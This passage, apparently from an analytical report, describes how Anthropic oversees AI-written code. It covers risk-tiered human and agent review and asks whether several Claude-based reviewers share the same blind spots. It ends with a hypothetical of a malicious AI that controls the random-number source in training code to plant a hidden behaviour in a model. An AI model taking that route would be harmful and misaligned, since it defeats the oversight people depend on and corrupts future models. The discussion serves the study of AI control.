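Leike expected AI-written alignment research to need especially close scrutiny, because it would influence how companies build the next AI systems. Anthropic says it is delegating a growing share of AI development to its own models. Clinton, the company's deputy security chief, describes how it checks the resulting code, without separating research code from product code.

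Anthropic divides its code by risk. People must approve every change to some codebases, while AI reviewers can approve changes to others. Several agents examine each change, each looking for a different kind of problem, and people read a sample of the automatic approvals, weighted towards risky changes. At first, new AI reviewers only post comments for people to approve. The company records every approval and the reasons for it.

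Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% once agents reviewed nearly all of them. Clinton credits a rule that agents must prove their findings are valid. More comments don't necessarily mean fewer flaws get through. A more useful figure is his estimate that the automatic checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website.

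Clinton also says the separate reviewers don't share biases and blind spots. This is doubtful if they all use versions of Claude, because repeated reviews by one model tend to miss many of the same bugs. O'Reilly describes a review process with five to ten agents in which the human reviewer skims most changes for design problems and assumes the agents have dealt with correctness. A bug that all the agents miss could then get through review.

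Research code is harder to check than a website in one respect, because a mistake in it may produce a believable wrong result instead of a crash. Leike gives the example of a malicious AI system that writes training code and secretly controls the code's source of random numbers, which can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in the trained model. Isolating the training program wouldn't prevent this, because the program is supposed to produce the model. A proof that the code carries out the training method correctly wouldn't prevent it either, unless the specification covered the source of random numbers.
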